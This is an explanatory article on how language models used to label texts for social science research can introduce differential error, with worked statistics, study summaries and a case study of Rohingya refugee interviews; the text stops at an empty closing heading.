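# Bias from language models in social science text annotation, and human validation as a safeguard

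## How language models label text for social research, and what bias means here

Text annotation, also called labelling or coding, means assigning each text in a collection to categories that a researcher has defined. A political scientist might mark every tweet about a law as for, against or neutral. A sociologist might mark the interview answers in which a parent expresses an ambition for a child. The researcher can then treat the labels as variables to count, compare across groups or put into a regression.

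Since 2023 social scientists have been using large language models to label text. These are programs, such as ChatGPT, that predict how a piece of text is likely to continue. If the text describes some categories and then presents a tweet, a likely continuation is a label for the tweet. Some of these labels will be wrong, as some human labels are. The errors become a problem for research when they are concentrated in particular groups of speakers or particular settings.

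### From student coders to language models

Before language models, a researcher with a large collection of texts could train assistants, usually students, who produced good labels but were expensive. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, cost much less, but their labels could be too poor for complicated categories or languages other than English. The third option was to train a classifier, a smaller statistical model that learns a category from examples, but this usually meant paying people to label a great many examples first.

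An early paper, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), spurred the change. The researchers used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of which their assistants had labelled for a previous study. They gave the assistants' written instructions, with no worked examples, to Mechanical Turk workers and to ChatGPT. They counted a label as accurate if it matched the one that two trained assistants had agreed on. ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd price. The researchers hired only well-rated crowd workers, all in the United States, with Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90 per cent.

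Their figures on consistency need careful interpretation. Two trained assistants chose the same label 79 per cent of the time and two crowd workers 56 per cent, while two runs of ChatGPT matched 91 or 97 per cent of the time, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. But two runs of one model are not independent in the way two human coders are. If the model misread a category the same way every time, its runs would still match perfectly. Accuracy also varied widely. On the simple question of whether a text was relevant to the topic, ChatGPT scored 83 per cent on tweets from members of the US Congress and 59 per cent on a fresh sample of tweets about content moderation.

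Other work from that year was less enthusiastic. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, tested 13 models on 25 English-language benchmarks and found that carefully trained classifiers still mostly labelled text better. They recommended adding the models to human annotation teams. Even so, a tool that needed no training data let researchers study questions that had previously been too expensive to study.

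Models have since improved and the price has kept falling. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, ran 3,962 of the Gilardi team's tweets through eight newer models. When labelling tweets for relevance, all six models from companies other than OpenAI stayed above 83 per cent accuracy, even with a thousand tweets in one prompt. ChatGPT had scored 70 per cent on tweets from the same topic and period, though without the worked examples that the newer models received. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on four variables with a mid-priced model costs about $337 if the model handles one tweet and one variable at a time, and under $50 if the researcher groups tweets and variables in each prompt.

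Pipal and colleagues call language models standard tools for content analysis, which seems fair for computational work. A review by Tariq Choucair, which Bruns (2025) describes in *A New Literature Review of LLM Usage Patterns in Computational Communication Research*, found 1,434 articles that used generative AI in content analysis, and the number began rising sharply in 2023. Adoption has been slower in the most prestigious journals. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight of these journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that prompted a model to measure a social concept, 25 of them by annotating data.

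Surveys also suggest that only a minority of researchers use generative AI for analysis. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 433 authors from sociology journals. About 22 per cent of computational scholars and 14 per cent of the rest reported using generative AI at the analysis stage, which includes getting help with code. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 81 per cent of 1,260 social scientists had used AI in research, but that figure covers every kind of use, and the respondents had signed up for a study that offered them access to the company's tools.

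### One answer, from concept to regression

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses a dataset in which a simple scripted chatbot asked university students a fixed list of questions about their study goals for the week, in effect a short structured interview. One student wrote, "I would like to catch up on my geography reading." When the chatbot asked for detail, the student mentioned either reading the book for last week and this week or taking notes from a friend's notes, and proposed measuring progress by pages written per day.

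The concept the researchers want to measure is how specific the goal is. A concept is too loose to apply directly to a text, so they need a codebook, which gives written definitions and rules to whoever does the labelling. Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld developed the codebook used here. It gives 0 to a very broad goal ("Prepare for the tutorial"), 1 to a goal that explains some of its terms but leaves others vague, and 2 to a goal with nothing vague in it.

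The researcher then writes the prompt, the text that the model receives. It describes the situation and the task, sets out the scoring rules and ends with the student's whole conversation. A prompt is called zero-shot if it contains only instructions and few-shot if it also includes a few labelled examples. The researcher also chooses settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, and normally sets it to zero so that a second run gives nearly the same result.

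For the geography student, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, produced several paragraphs of commentary and a score of 1. According to the commentary, the goal had become more definite over the conversation but still lacked amounts and deadlines.

The researcher then has to extract the 1 from the model's paragraphs. Models may write "two", or "this conversation scores a 2", and a script that searches for digits can make mistakes. Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which forces the reply into a set form, here a whole number from 0 to 2 and a separate field for the reasoning. Choices made during extraction can alter the data. If a model refuses to label texts on a sensitive subject and the researcher drops them, those texts are missing from the dataset for a reason related to their content. Only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined reported how the researchers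 extracted their labels.

The number goes into a row of a dataset, next to an identifier, the conversation and the student's course grade on a scale from 1 to 10. The last step is the downstream analysis, the regression or comparison that uses the labels as data. Here, a researcher could regress grades on specificity, and the slope would estimate the difference in grade points associated with one extra point of specificity. That regression uses the 1 as a fact about the student, just as it uses the grade.

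### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers check a model's labels by comparing a sample of them with human reference labels, which people, ideally experts, assign to the same texts using the same codebook. Many call these reference labels the gold standard. In an example with invented numbers, experts and a model both read the same 200 interview answers and mark whether each one has a certain feature.

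| | Model: present | Model: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: present** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Experts: absent** | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| **Total** | 55 | 145 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the two sets of labels match, here 175 out of 200, or 88 per cent. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because a program that marked every answer "absent" would score 75 per cent. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right, here 40 of 55, or 0.73. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of answers without the feature that the model wrongly marks as having it, here 15 of 150, or 0.10. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.76 here. Because the harmonic mean is close to the lower of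 the two numbers, a model cannot get a high F1 by marking the feature as present in every answer or in almost none.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), where expected disagreement is the amount that would result from randomly shuffling all the labels. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than shuffling would produce. For the table above, alpha is 0.68.

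Fang and colleagues compared their model's specificity scores with an expert's on ten conversations. The scores matched on three, and the model scored one point higher on the other seven. For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference, which is 0.7 here. Pairing the twenty scores at random would give an average of 0.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.22. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.89.

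Alpha can also show that a codebook is incomplete. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite a scheme for coding how politicians claim credit after European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A language model with a zero-shot prompt is in the same position as the independent coders, because it lacks the discussions in which the original team settled the hard cases.

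### Three meanings of bias

In research that uses labels as data, bias mainly means differential error, which is error whose rate or direction varies with a characteristic of the speaker or the setting. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) use the word in this technical sense in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, a study of interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts.

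The invented table shows how easily such errors can go unnoticed. Suppose that 100 of the answers come from rural speakers and 100 from urban speakers, that each group has 25 true cases, and that the model finds 20 of them in each. If the 15 false positives were split seven and eight between the groups, they would do little harm. If one were rural and fourteen were urban, the false positive rate would be 1 per cent for rural speakers and 19 per cent for urban ones. The model would then label 21 rural answers and 34 urban ones as having the feature, although the experts found no difference between the groups. Precision, recall, F1 and alpha for the whole sample would be the same in both cases. Of the 93 papers on annotation with language models that Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed for *Large Language Model Hacking*, only four raised the concern that wrong labels could affect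 later statistical conclusions.

Rough translation of one group's interviews could be enough to cause differential error, even if the model has no prejudice. The error can also occur when the total number of labels is correct. If there were 50 real cases, a model that missed 12 rural ones and added 12 false urban ones would still count 50.

People also use the word bias for stereotyped or partisan judgement, where a cue about who is speaking changes the label given to the same statement. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) found that models drew on party names when they judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. Whether this tendency damages a particular study depends on the texts and on the comparison. It has no effect if the texts carry no sign of party. If they do, but the study compares men with women whose speeches are spread across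 the parties in the same way, the errors will vary by party but not by sex. The overall share of negative statements may also be correct, because labels that are too negative for one party can be offset by labels that are too positive for another.

Over-assignment is a different fault, in which the model applies a label too often, or scores too high, across all the texts. The goal-specificity scores are an example. When Fang and colleagues read the model's stated reasons, they found that it was scoring goals higher for being measurable and actionable, which are separate concepts from specificity. The diagnosed cause was a definition that lacked detail, which had nothing to do with who the student was.

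For a yes-or-no category, comparing precision with recall shows whether a model over-assigns the label. Precision is the number of correct labels divided by the number the model assigned, and recall is the number of correct labels divided by the number of true cases. Precision is therefore lower than recall exactly when the model uses the label more often than the experts do. Tai and Li screen categories by this gap. In one of their cases, which used news reports of political violence in Pakistan, the model under-assigned the label for government attacks on civilians. Its precision was 0.85 and its recall was 0.46, so it used the label only about half as often as the reference coders did.

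If a model scores every student too high by the same amount, comparisons between students can still be correct. In a simulation, Fang and colleagues raised every specificity score by one point, and the slope of the regression stayed at 0.49 while only the intercept changed. Real scores rarely shift so evenly, because the scale stops at 2 and a student who deserves a 2 cannot be marked higher. In the ten conversations, the model also gave a 2 to the two students whom the expert had scored 2, so the only scores that were too high belonged to students with less specific goals.

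Five students the expert had scored 1 now had the same score as the two with fully specific goals. If one group of students states precise goals more often than another, most of the over-scoring will affect the group that does so less often, so a general tendency to score too high will produce an error that differs between groups.

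## How labelling errors become false findings

A language model that gives yes-or-no labels can miss true cases and produce false positives. Medical tests make the same two kinds of error, so epidemiologists have long had a formula for how these errors affect a measured percentage. The formula applies equally well to labelled texts.

### What errors do to a percentage

Prevalence is the share of texts that have a feature. The observed prevalence is the share that the model labels as having it:

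observed prevalence = true prevalence × detection rate + (1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate

The detection rate is also called recall. The formula adds the real cases the model found to the texts it labelled by mistake.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test detects about 94 per cent of infections and wrongly flags about 3 per cent of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated true prevalence of 2.4 per cent. At that prevalence, there are about forty uninfected people for every infected one, so more than half of the positive results would be false even though the test is right about 97 per cent of the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard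 error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false positive rate comes from only 32 uninfected people.

Now suppose that a researcher compares two groups of speakers, and that the model has the same error rates in both. Subtracting one observed prevalence from the other gives:

observed gap = true gap × (detection rate − false positive rate)

With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the multiplier is 0.85, so a real gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points. If there is no real gap, any observed gap is due to chance.

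Unequal error rates are more dangerous. Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 texts, and 1,000 texts in each group have the feature. The model finds 900 of these in each group, but it also wrongly applies the label to 5 per cent of the other texts in group A (200 texts) and 12 per cent of those in group B (480 texts). In total, it labels 1,100 texts in group A (22.0 per cent) and 1,380 in group B (27.6 per cent), although the true rate is 20 per cent in both.

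The usual test for a difference between two percentages gives a p-value below one in a billion. This is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the groups were the same and the labels were right. Here the groups are the same, and labelling errors produced the gap. The model's overall accuracy is 91 per cent and its F1 score is 0.80, so a routine check would probably not have stopped the study.

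The same error rates can also hide a real gap or reverse it, depending on the true percentages:

| True prevalence (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Observed prevalence (A, B) | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 5%, 5% | 22.0%, 30.5% | It shrinks from 10 points to 8.5 |
| 20%, 20% | 5%, 12% | 22.0%, 27.6% | A false gap of 5.6 points appears |
| 26.6%, 20% | 5%, 12% | 27.6%, 27.6% | A real gap of 6.6 points disappears |
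| 24%, 20% | 5%, 12% | 25.4%, 27.6% | Group B now looks higher than group A |

When the true prevalence is the same in both groups, the size of the false gap is:

false gap = prevalence × difference in detection rates + (1 − prevalence) × difference in false positive rates

When a feature is rare, nearly all the error in its measured frequency comes from false positives. If only 2 per cent of the texts in each group had the feature, the model in the example would label 6.7 per cent of group A's texts and 13.6 per cent of group B's as having it, and a researcher would conclude that it was twice as common in group B. Many categories in social research are rare, because most interview answers do not express a given ambition or fear.

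Differences in detection rates between groups can bias an estimate in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies that compare infection in vaccinated and unvaccinated people using an odds ratio. When the test detected 97.5 per cent of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5 per cent among the unvaccinated, the median odds ratio was 9 per cent too high. When the rates were swapped, it was 4 per cent too low. A false positive rate of 1 per cent always raised the odds ratio, by 8 to 38 per cent, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

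### Random and differential error

Epidemiologists call mistakes non-differential if they are equally likely in the groups being compared. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), says that non-differential mistakes about who was exposed to something usually push the estimated effect towards zero.

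Non-differential error in text annotation can come from ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgements and randomness in a model's output, all of which Fang and colleagues mention. A researcher who finds a difference despite this kind of error can be fairly confident that the error did not create it. Finding no difference is more worrying, because the error may have shrunk a real difference until the test could no longer detect it.

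*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compares random and differential error in a simulation of 10,000 patient records. Half of the patients take a new drug and the rest take an older one, and an annotator marks whether each record mentions a bad reaction. About 50 per cent of patients on the new drug have a reaction, compared with 30 per cent of those on the older one. The true effect of the new drug in the study's logistic regression is 1.0.

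An annotator who flips 15 per cent of the labels at random is 85 per cent accurate and produces an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators are about 94 per cent accurate but distort the estimate more, because their mistakes depend on which drug the patient takes. One misses 25 per cent of the reactions among patients on the new drug and only 1 per cent among the rest, which lowers the estimate to 0.37 and makes the drug look much safer than it is. The other misses 3 per cent of reactions among patients on the new drug and 30 per cent among the rest, which raises the estimate to 1.43.

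Yang and Wang explain that the estimate is unbiased only if the errors average out to zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. Random flipping does not meet this condition. Half of the patients on the new drug have a reaction, so about as many labels flip from yes to no as from no to yes, and the errors cancel. Only 30 per cent of the other patients have a reaction, so more labels flip from no to yes than from yes to no, and the observed share rises to 36 per cent. The gap between the groups falls from 20 percentage points to 14.

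### Why high accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is an average over all the texts, while a comparison depends on which texts the mistakes fall on. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, make this precise for a regression that uses the label as an explanatory variable. A regression finds its coefficients by solving a set of equations, and wrong labels distort those equations by

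distortion = average of (label error × influence of the label)

The label error is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. A text's influence is how much its contribution to the equations would change if its label switched from no to yes. Accuracy depends only on how often labels are wrong, but the distortion can be large even with few errors if they are concentrated on texts whose influence is in the same direction.

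Wrong labels also make a study look more certain than it is. Researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90 per cent accurate, and the intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

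This happens because the width of the interval reflects the number of texts but not the labelling errors. In the two-group example, with 500 texts per group, the interval would include the true gap of zero about 46 per cent of the time. With 5,000 texts per group, it would almost never do so. More data makes the problem worse because the interval narrows around the wrong answer, 5.6 points. This matters particularly for language models, since their main attraction is that they make very large samples affordable.

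Labelling errors can bias even a simple estimate of how common a category is. Egami and colleagues took benchmark datasets from a study by Ziems and colleagues and used Flan-UL2, one of the better models in that study, to estimate the share of texts in each category. The misinformation labels were 78 per cent accurate, above the 70 per cent that Ziems and colleagues had suggested might be enough for some lower-stakes or aggregate analyses. But the estimated share was off by 9 percentage points, and the confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1 per cent of the time. The emotion labels were 70 per cent accurate, yet the estimates were off by 2 points on average and the intervals contained the true share 67 per cent of the time. The estimates for emotions were better despite the less accurate labels, presumably because more of the misses and false positives cancelled out.

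Some researchers try to solve the problem by asking several models and taking the majority answer. Egami and Shin warn that this may reduce mistakes without justifying the assumption that none remain. In the two-group example, suppose that three models have the error rates given above and that their mistakes are completely independent. A majority vote would cut the false positive rate to 0.7 per cent in group A and 4.0 per cent in group B. The false gap would fall from 5.6 points to 2.6, which is still highly significant with 5,000 texts per group. In practice the vote would probably help less, because some texts are hard for every model, and it would not reduce the gap at all if all three models made the same mistakes.

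### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions on real texts. They call the problem "LLM hacking", which covers both accidental errors and deliberate manipulation of models and prompts. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, including judgements of humour, topic, political ideology and attitudes to climate change. They ran 18 models, all versions of Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma or GPT-4o, with several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The smallest model had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set a model's behaviour.

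The team split each dataset into two groups in many ways and asked whether the feature was more common in one group than in the other. About half of the 2,361 resulting hypotheses grouped the texts by information that came with them, such as the author's sex. The rest grouped them by keywords, such as whether a tweet contained the word "Trump". The team tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, using the usual 5 per cent significance level.

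Errors in a model's labels can lead to four kinds of wrong conclusion. In a Type I error, the model's labels produce a significant difference that the human labels do not. In a Type II error, the model's labels miss a difference that the human labels show. A Type S error gets the sign wrong, so the group with more of the feature appears to have less. A Type M error gets the direction right but the magnitude wrong.

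| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size (Type M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

The headline error rates are 31 per cent for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest. Each is an average of two rates: how often the model's labels show a difference where the human labels show none, and how often they miss or reverse a difference that the human labels show. These figures do not measure the share of published findings that are wrong, because the team generated the hypotheses automatically and real studies may test larger or smaller effects.

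The Type I column is the most worrying. A valid test should produce a false difference about 5 per cent of the time, and random labels came close to that, at 8 per cent. Labels from GPT-4o and from the smallest Llama model each did so 26 per cent of the time. Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences but produced almost as many false ones. Random errors would not create this many false differences, which means that many of the models' errors must have varied between the groups. The team also flipped some correct labels at random until their F1 score matched that of a model's labels. For several models and tasks, these random flips did less harm to the conclusions than the model's own mistakes.

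Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was usually wrong. When GPT-4o's labels correctly identified a difference, the estimate was within 10 per cent of the size found with human labels only 2.7 per cent of the time.

Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these 18, and better annotation was associated with fewer wrong conclusions in this study, so the current risk is probably lower than 31 per cent. It is hard to say how much lower, because the rate of false differences was almost the same for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 70 billion.

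#### What predicts a wrong conclusion

The team also looked for warning signs by fitting a regression to 1.4 million results and dividing the explained variation among the predictors. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57 per cent of it, the task for 21 per cent and the distance from the significance threshold for 10 per cent. The F1 score accounted for only 8 per cent. Whether prompts were zero-shot or few-shot, and short or detailed, accounted for almost nothing.

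These are shares of a small total, since all the predictors together explained about 15 per cent of the variation. The team point out that such figures tend to be low for yes-or-no outcomes. Still, a researcher who knew all these predictors for a study often could not tell whether its conclusion was wrong.

Results near the threshold were the least reliable. When the analysis with human labels just failed to reach significance, the model's labels made the difference significant in close to 70 per cent of cases. But errors were also common far from the threshold, so even a very small p-value, such as the one below a billionth in the two-group example, offers limited reassurance.

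The rate of wrong conclusions varied widely by task. It was 5 per cent or less for several of the larger models when labelling humour, but passed 65 per cent for some models on tasks such as judging factual accuracy or political ideology. Labels with high F1 scores could still lead to wrong conclusions. When the task was to identify whether school pupils' essays about their future mentioned being a housewife, the team found labels with an F1 of 0.93 that led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk either.

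A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98 per cent of those with a real difference, at least one combination made it disappear, and for 68 per cent at least one reversed it. When the team allowed only the seven best models, they could still create or hide a difference in about 70 per cent of cases. At least one combination almost always gave the right answer too, but an honest researcher who tried only one combination would not have known whether its answer was right.

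### Is the conclusion from human labels the right one?

All these error rates depend on the assumption that the analysis with human labels gives the true answer. There are two reasons to doubt this, apart from the wider dispute about whether human labels should be the standard.

The human labels contain errors of their own. Baumann and colleagues tried to limit these by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed, and they report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91. That average overstates how well the annotators agreed, because many of the tasks have an alpha of exactly 1 only because the team had already removed every disagreement. Two tasks about politeness had alphas of 0.26 and 0.38, and more than a third of the tasks had only one reference label per text, so nobody could measure agreement on them. If random human errors shrank a real difference until it was no longer significant,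 a model that correctly found the difference would be counted as making a Type I error.

On the other hand, removing the disputed texts leaves the easier ones, so the models might have done worse on the full datasets.

The other reason is that a significance test can be wrong even if every label is right. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, although the two estimates may be almost identical. To check how often this happened, the team tested whether the two estimates differed significantly. They did in 58 to 66 per cent of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, so in more than a third there was no clear evidence that the model's labels had changed the estimate. But the estimates also differed significantly in 21 to 28 per cent of the conclusions that the study counted as correct.

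The team also allowed for the possibility that some of the significant differences in the human data were due to chance. The overall risk changed little, but Type I errors became more common, by about 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, and the other types became less common. This suggests to me that 31 per cent is a rough figure that depends on how one defines a wrong conclusion, and that it is unlikely to be mostly an artefact of the human labels.

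Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoided the issue by choosing two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each peer review in a set from 2020. Public language models were not yet widely available, so the true share of AI reviews is presumably zero. In the other, models read food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. Nothing happened between the days to change what people ate, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time.

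The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some of them deliberately slanted, on 20 models, including several released in 2026. They counted a false effect if a model attributed at least 3 per cent of the reviews to AI, or chose the later day at least 53 per cent of the time. False effects appeared on both tasks, and errors in human labels could not have caused them because there were no human labels. When a combination produced a false effect with one model, the next model released failed to reproduce it in 73.9 per cent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 per cent for the diaries.

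The diary result needs some caution because the test used 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would reach 53 per cent about three times in ten, so some of these effects may have appeared or disappeared by chance. The reviews are better evidence, because every "AI" label there is a mistake.

### Changing the model changes the estimate

Comparing models with one another also avoids having to decide whether the human labels are right. If a researcher runs the same analysis on two models' labels for the same texts and the estimates differ, the difference must come from the labels, and at most one estimate can be correct.

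Yang and Wang did this with two published studies, using eight models that anyone can download. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American elementary schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the programme had improved the scores for social studies essays by an estimated 0.44. When the models scored the same essays, all eight sets of scores showed a significant improvement, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. A school district weighing the programme's cost against its benefits could reach a different decision depending on which estimate it used.

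The model that agreed best with the human raters was not the one whose estimate of the programme's effect was closest to theirs. Gpt-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but gave a fairly modest estimate. Gemma-3-27B's scores had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest estimate of the eight models. Random noise cannot explain this, since it would tend to shrink the estimate more for the model that agreed less with the raters. A model could agree well with the raters overall and still produce a low estimate if it marked pupils in the programme too harshly.

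The second study examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Crowd workers had judged whether each news item attributed events to Russian officials. The original researchers found that the network was about 24 percentage points more likely to link officials to good news than to bad. Some of the models' labels, including those from Gpt-oss-120B, supported this finding. Labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it, making the network seem more likely to blame officials for bad news than to credit them for good news.

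The sets of labels differed from one another on 29 to 66 per cent of the news items. This much disagreement suggests that the category itself was unclear, and the crowd workers may have struggled with it too. Attribution in a news report is often implicit, so the label depends on how strong a hint counts as enough. If one model requires a stronger hint than another, and good and bad news differ in how openly they name officials, the two models' labels will lead to different conclusions about Russian television, even if neither model makes obvious mistakes.

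A researcher could not have avoided the problem by picking the model that had done best before, either. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human estimate in the reading trial, but it was one of the two models whose labels reversed the finding about Russian news.

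## Misreading of people and concepts that are rare in training data

Language models learn from very large collections of text in which some people, places and ideas hardly appear. Interviews from a refugee camp are more unusual material than Russian news or American school essays, especially when the annotation categories were devised by a few sociologists for a single project. Ashwin and colleagues studied such interviews and found direct evidence that a model's errors on unfamiliar material can depend on who is speaking.

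### Hopes for the eldest child

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, many of whom live in camps near Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. As part of a household survey, interviewers asked Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours what they hoped for their eldest child. The 2,407 interviews took place in Bengali or Rohingya. Transcribers wrote them all down in Bengali, and the researchers machine-translated the transcripts into English. An average interview had about 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words each.

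Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely, developed a set of codes and applied them to 789 interviews, one question and answer at a time. The study uses 19 of these codes. Some depend on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between ambition and aspiration. An ambition is concrete and measurable, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, while an aspiration concerns values, such as wanting a child to live with dignity. Other codes cover parents' ability to achieve these hopes, including their budget, knowledge and reliance on God.

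The 2023 draft tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained a description of one code, four worked examples and an instruction to interpret a single exchange before labelling it. The team also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' codes, a method they call iQual. They compared each method's labels with the sociologists' on 200 interviews kept out of the training data.

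| Method | Average F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.542 | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.414 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.290 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.274 | 85.1% |

The accuracy figures are high because each code is absent from most answers. The F1 scores are low for every method, including iQual, though iQual beat all three language models on 18 of the 19 codes.

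The language models overused most of the codes, some much more than others. ChatGPT found about three times as many secular aspirations as religious ones, while the sociologists found about 1.2 times as many. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would have overestimated how much more common secular aspirations were.

### Regressing the errors on who was speaking

To find out whether the errors depended on the speaker, Ashwin and colleagues ran a regression for each method and each code. In simplified form it looks like this:

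label error = a + b₁ × refugee + b₂ × parent's education + b₃ × child's sex + …

The label error is again +1, −1 or 0. The other characteristics were the parent's age and sex, the child's age, the number of children, household assets and income, and any history of trauma. If the errors are unrelated to the speaker, every coefficient b should differ from zero only by chance. An F-test checks all the coefficients at once by comparing the variation in the errors that the characteristics explain with the variation they don't.

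The iQual labels failed the test on one of 19 codes, about as many as would fail by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level if none of the labels were biased. The language models' labels failed on many of the codes.

A model can fail the F-test even if it understands both groups equally well. Suppose that 10 per cent of refugees' answers and 30 per cent of hosts' answers express a certain ambition. In both groups, the model finds 80 per cent of the true cases and wrongly labels 10 per cent of the other answers. It will overcount the ambition by 7 percentage points among refugees and by 1 point among hosts, so the F-test can detect a link between errors and refugee status even though the model's error rates are the same for both groups. A researcher who wants to know whether the model misreads refugees should also compare the detection rate and the false positive rate between the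 groups.

In regressions using the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambition significantly more often than hosts. With ChatGPT's labels, the refugee coefficient was negative but not significantly different from zero. A researcher using ChatGPT's labels would have missed a real difference, but would not have had significant evidence of the opposite one.

According to ChatGPT's labels in the same regression, parents were significantly more likely to have low educational ambitions for an eldest child who was a boy. The sociologists' labels showed no significant difference between boys and girls, and iQual's labels, which covered more interviews, gave weak evidence of the opposite difference. This is better evidence of differential error, because equal error rates do not create false gaps. But Ashwin and colleagues chose this code as an illustration, so it does not show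 how often such reversals happen.

### Four possible causes

The models might have done badly on these interviews for at least four reasons: the codes were rare, the text was translated, the concepts were specific to the project, and the training data contained little about the Rohingya. The study provides only a little evidence about which of these mattered most.

Some of the over-assignment probably happens because the codes are rare. The classifiers learned from thousands of coded exchanges how rarely each code applied. The language models had only four examples per code. In the prompt for religious aspirations, two of the four were positive, which could easily suggest that the code applies about half the time. A model with this problem would over-assign rare codes to any group of people, however well its training data covered them.

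Translation could explain why the errors differed between refugees and hosts. An interview held in Rohingya was translated into Bengali and then into English, so meaning could be lost at one more step than in an interview held in Bengali. The success of iQual does not rule this out, because a classifier can learn that an odd phrase in the translation usually goes with a certain code, while a language model with four examples has to infer the phrase's meaning. The models sometimes did this well, as when all three correctly labelled a parent's translated answer that began "Still in Noorani. After reading Noorani, he will read Hafezi" as a religious aspiration.

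The concepts were unusual too, and the prompts did not fully explain them. The instructions for religious aspirations do not distinguish an aspiration from an ambition. Under these instructions, a wish for the child to become an Islamic scholar or attend a madrasa counts as a religious aspiration, though it sounds like a concrete goal. Tai and Li point out that a model can disagree with a reference label because it failed to apply a clear rule, because the codebook left out the relevant distinction, or because the reference label is doubtful. Simply comparing the model's labels with the sociologists' codes counts all three as model errors.

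Ashwin and colleagues attribute over-assignment to preconceptions that the model learned from its training data, and they suspect that the problem will persist as models improve. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison group, such as parents in a country that is well represented in English text, with the same codes and the same kind of prompt. A careful human translation of some of the interviews would show how much of the error came from translation. The study does establish that the transcripts held enough information for a simple classifier to match the sociologists' coding more closely than the language models did.

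### Newer models and refugee interviews

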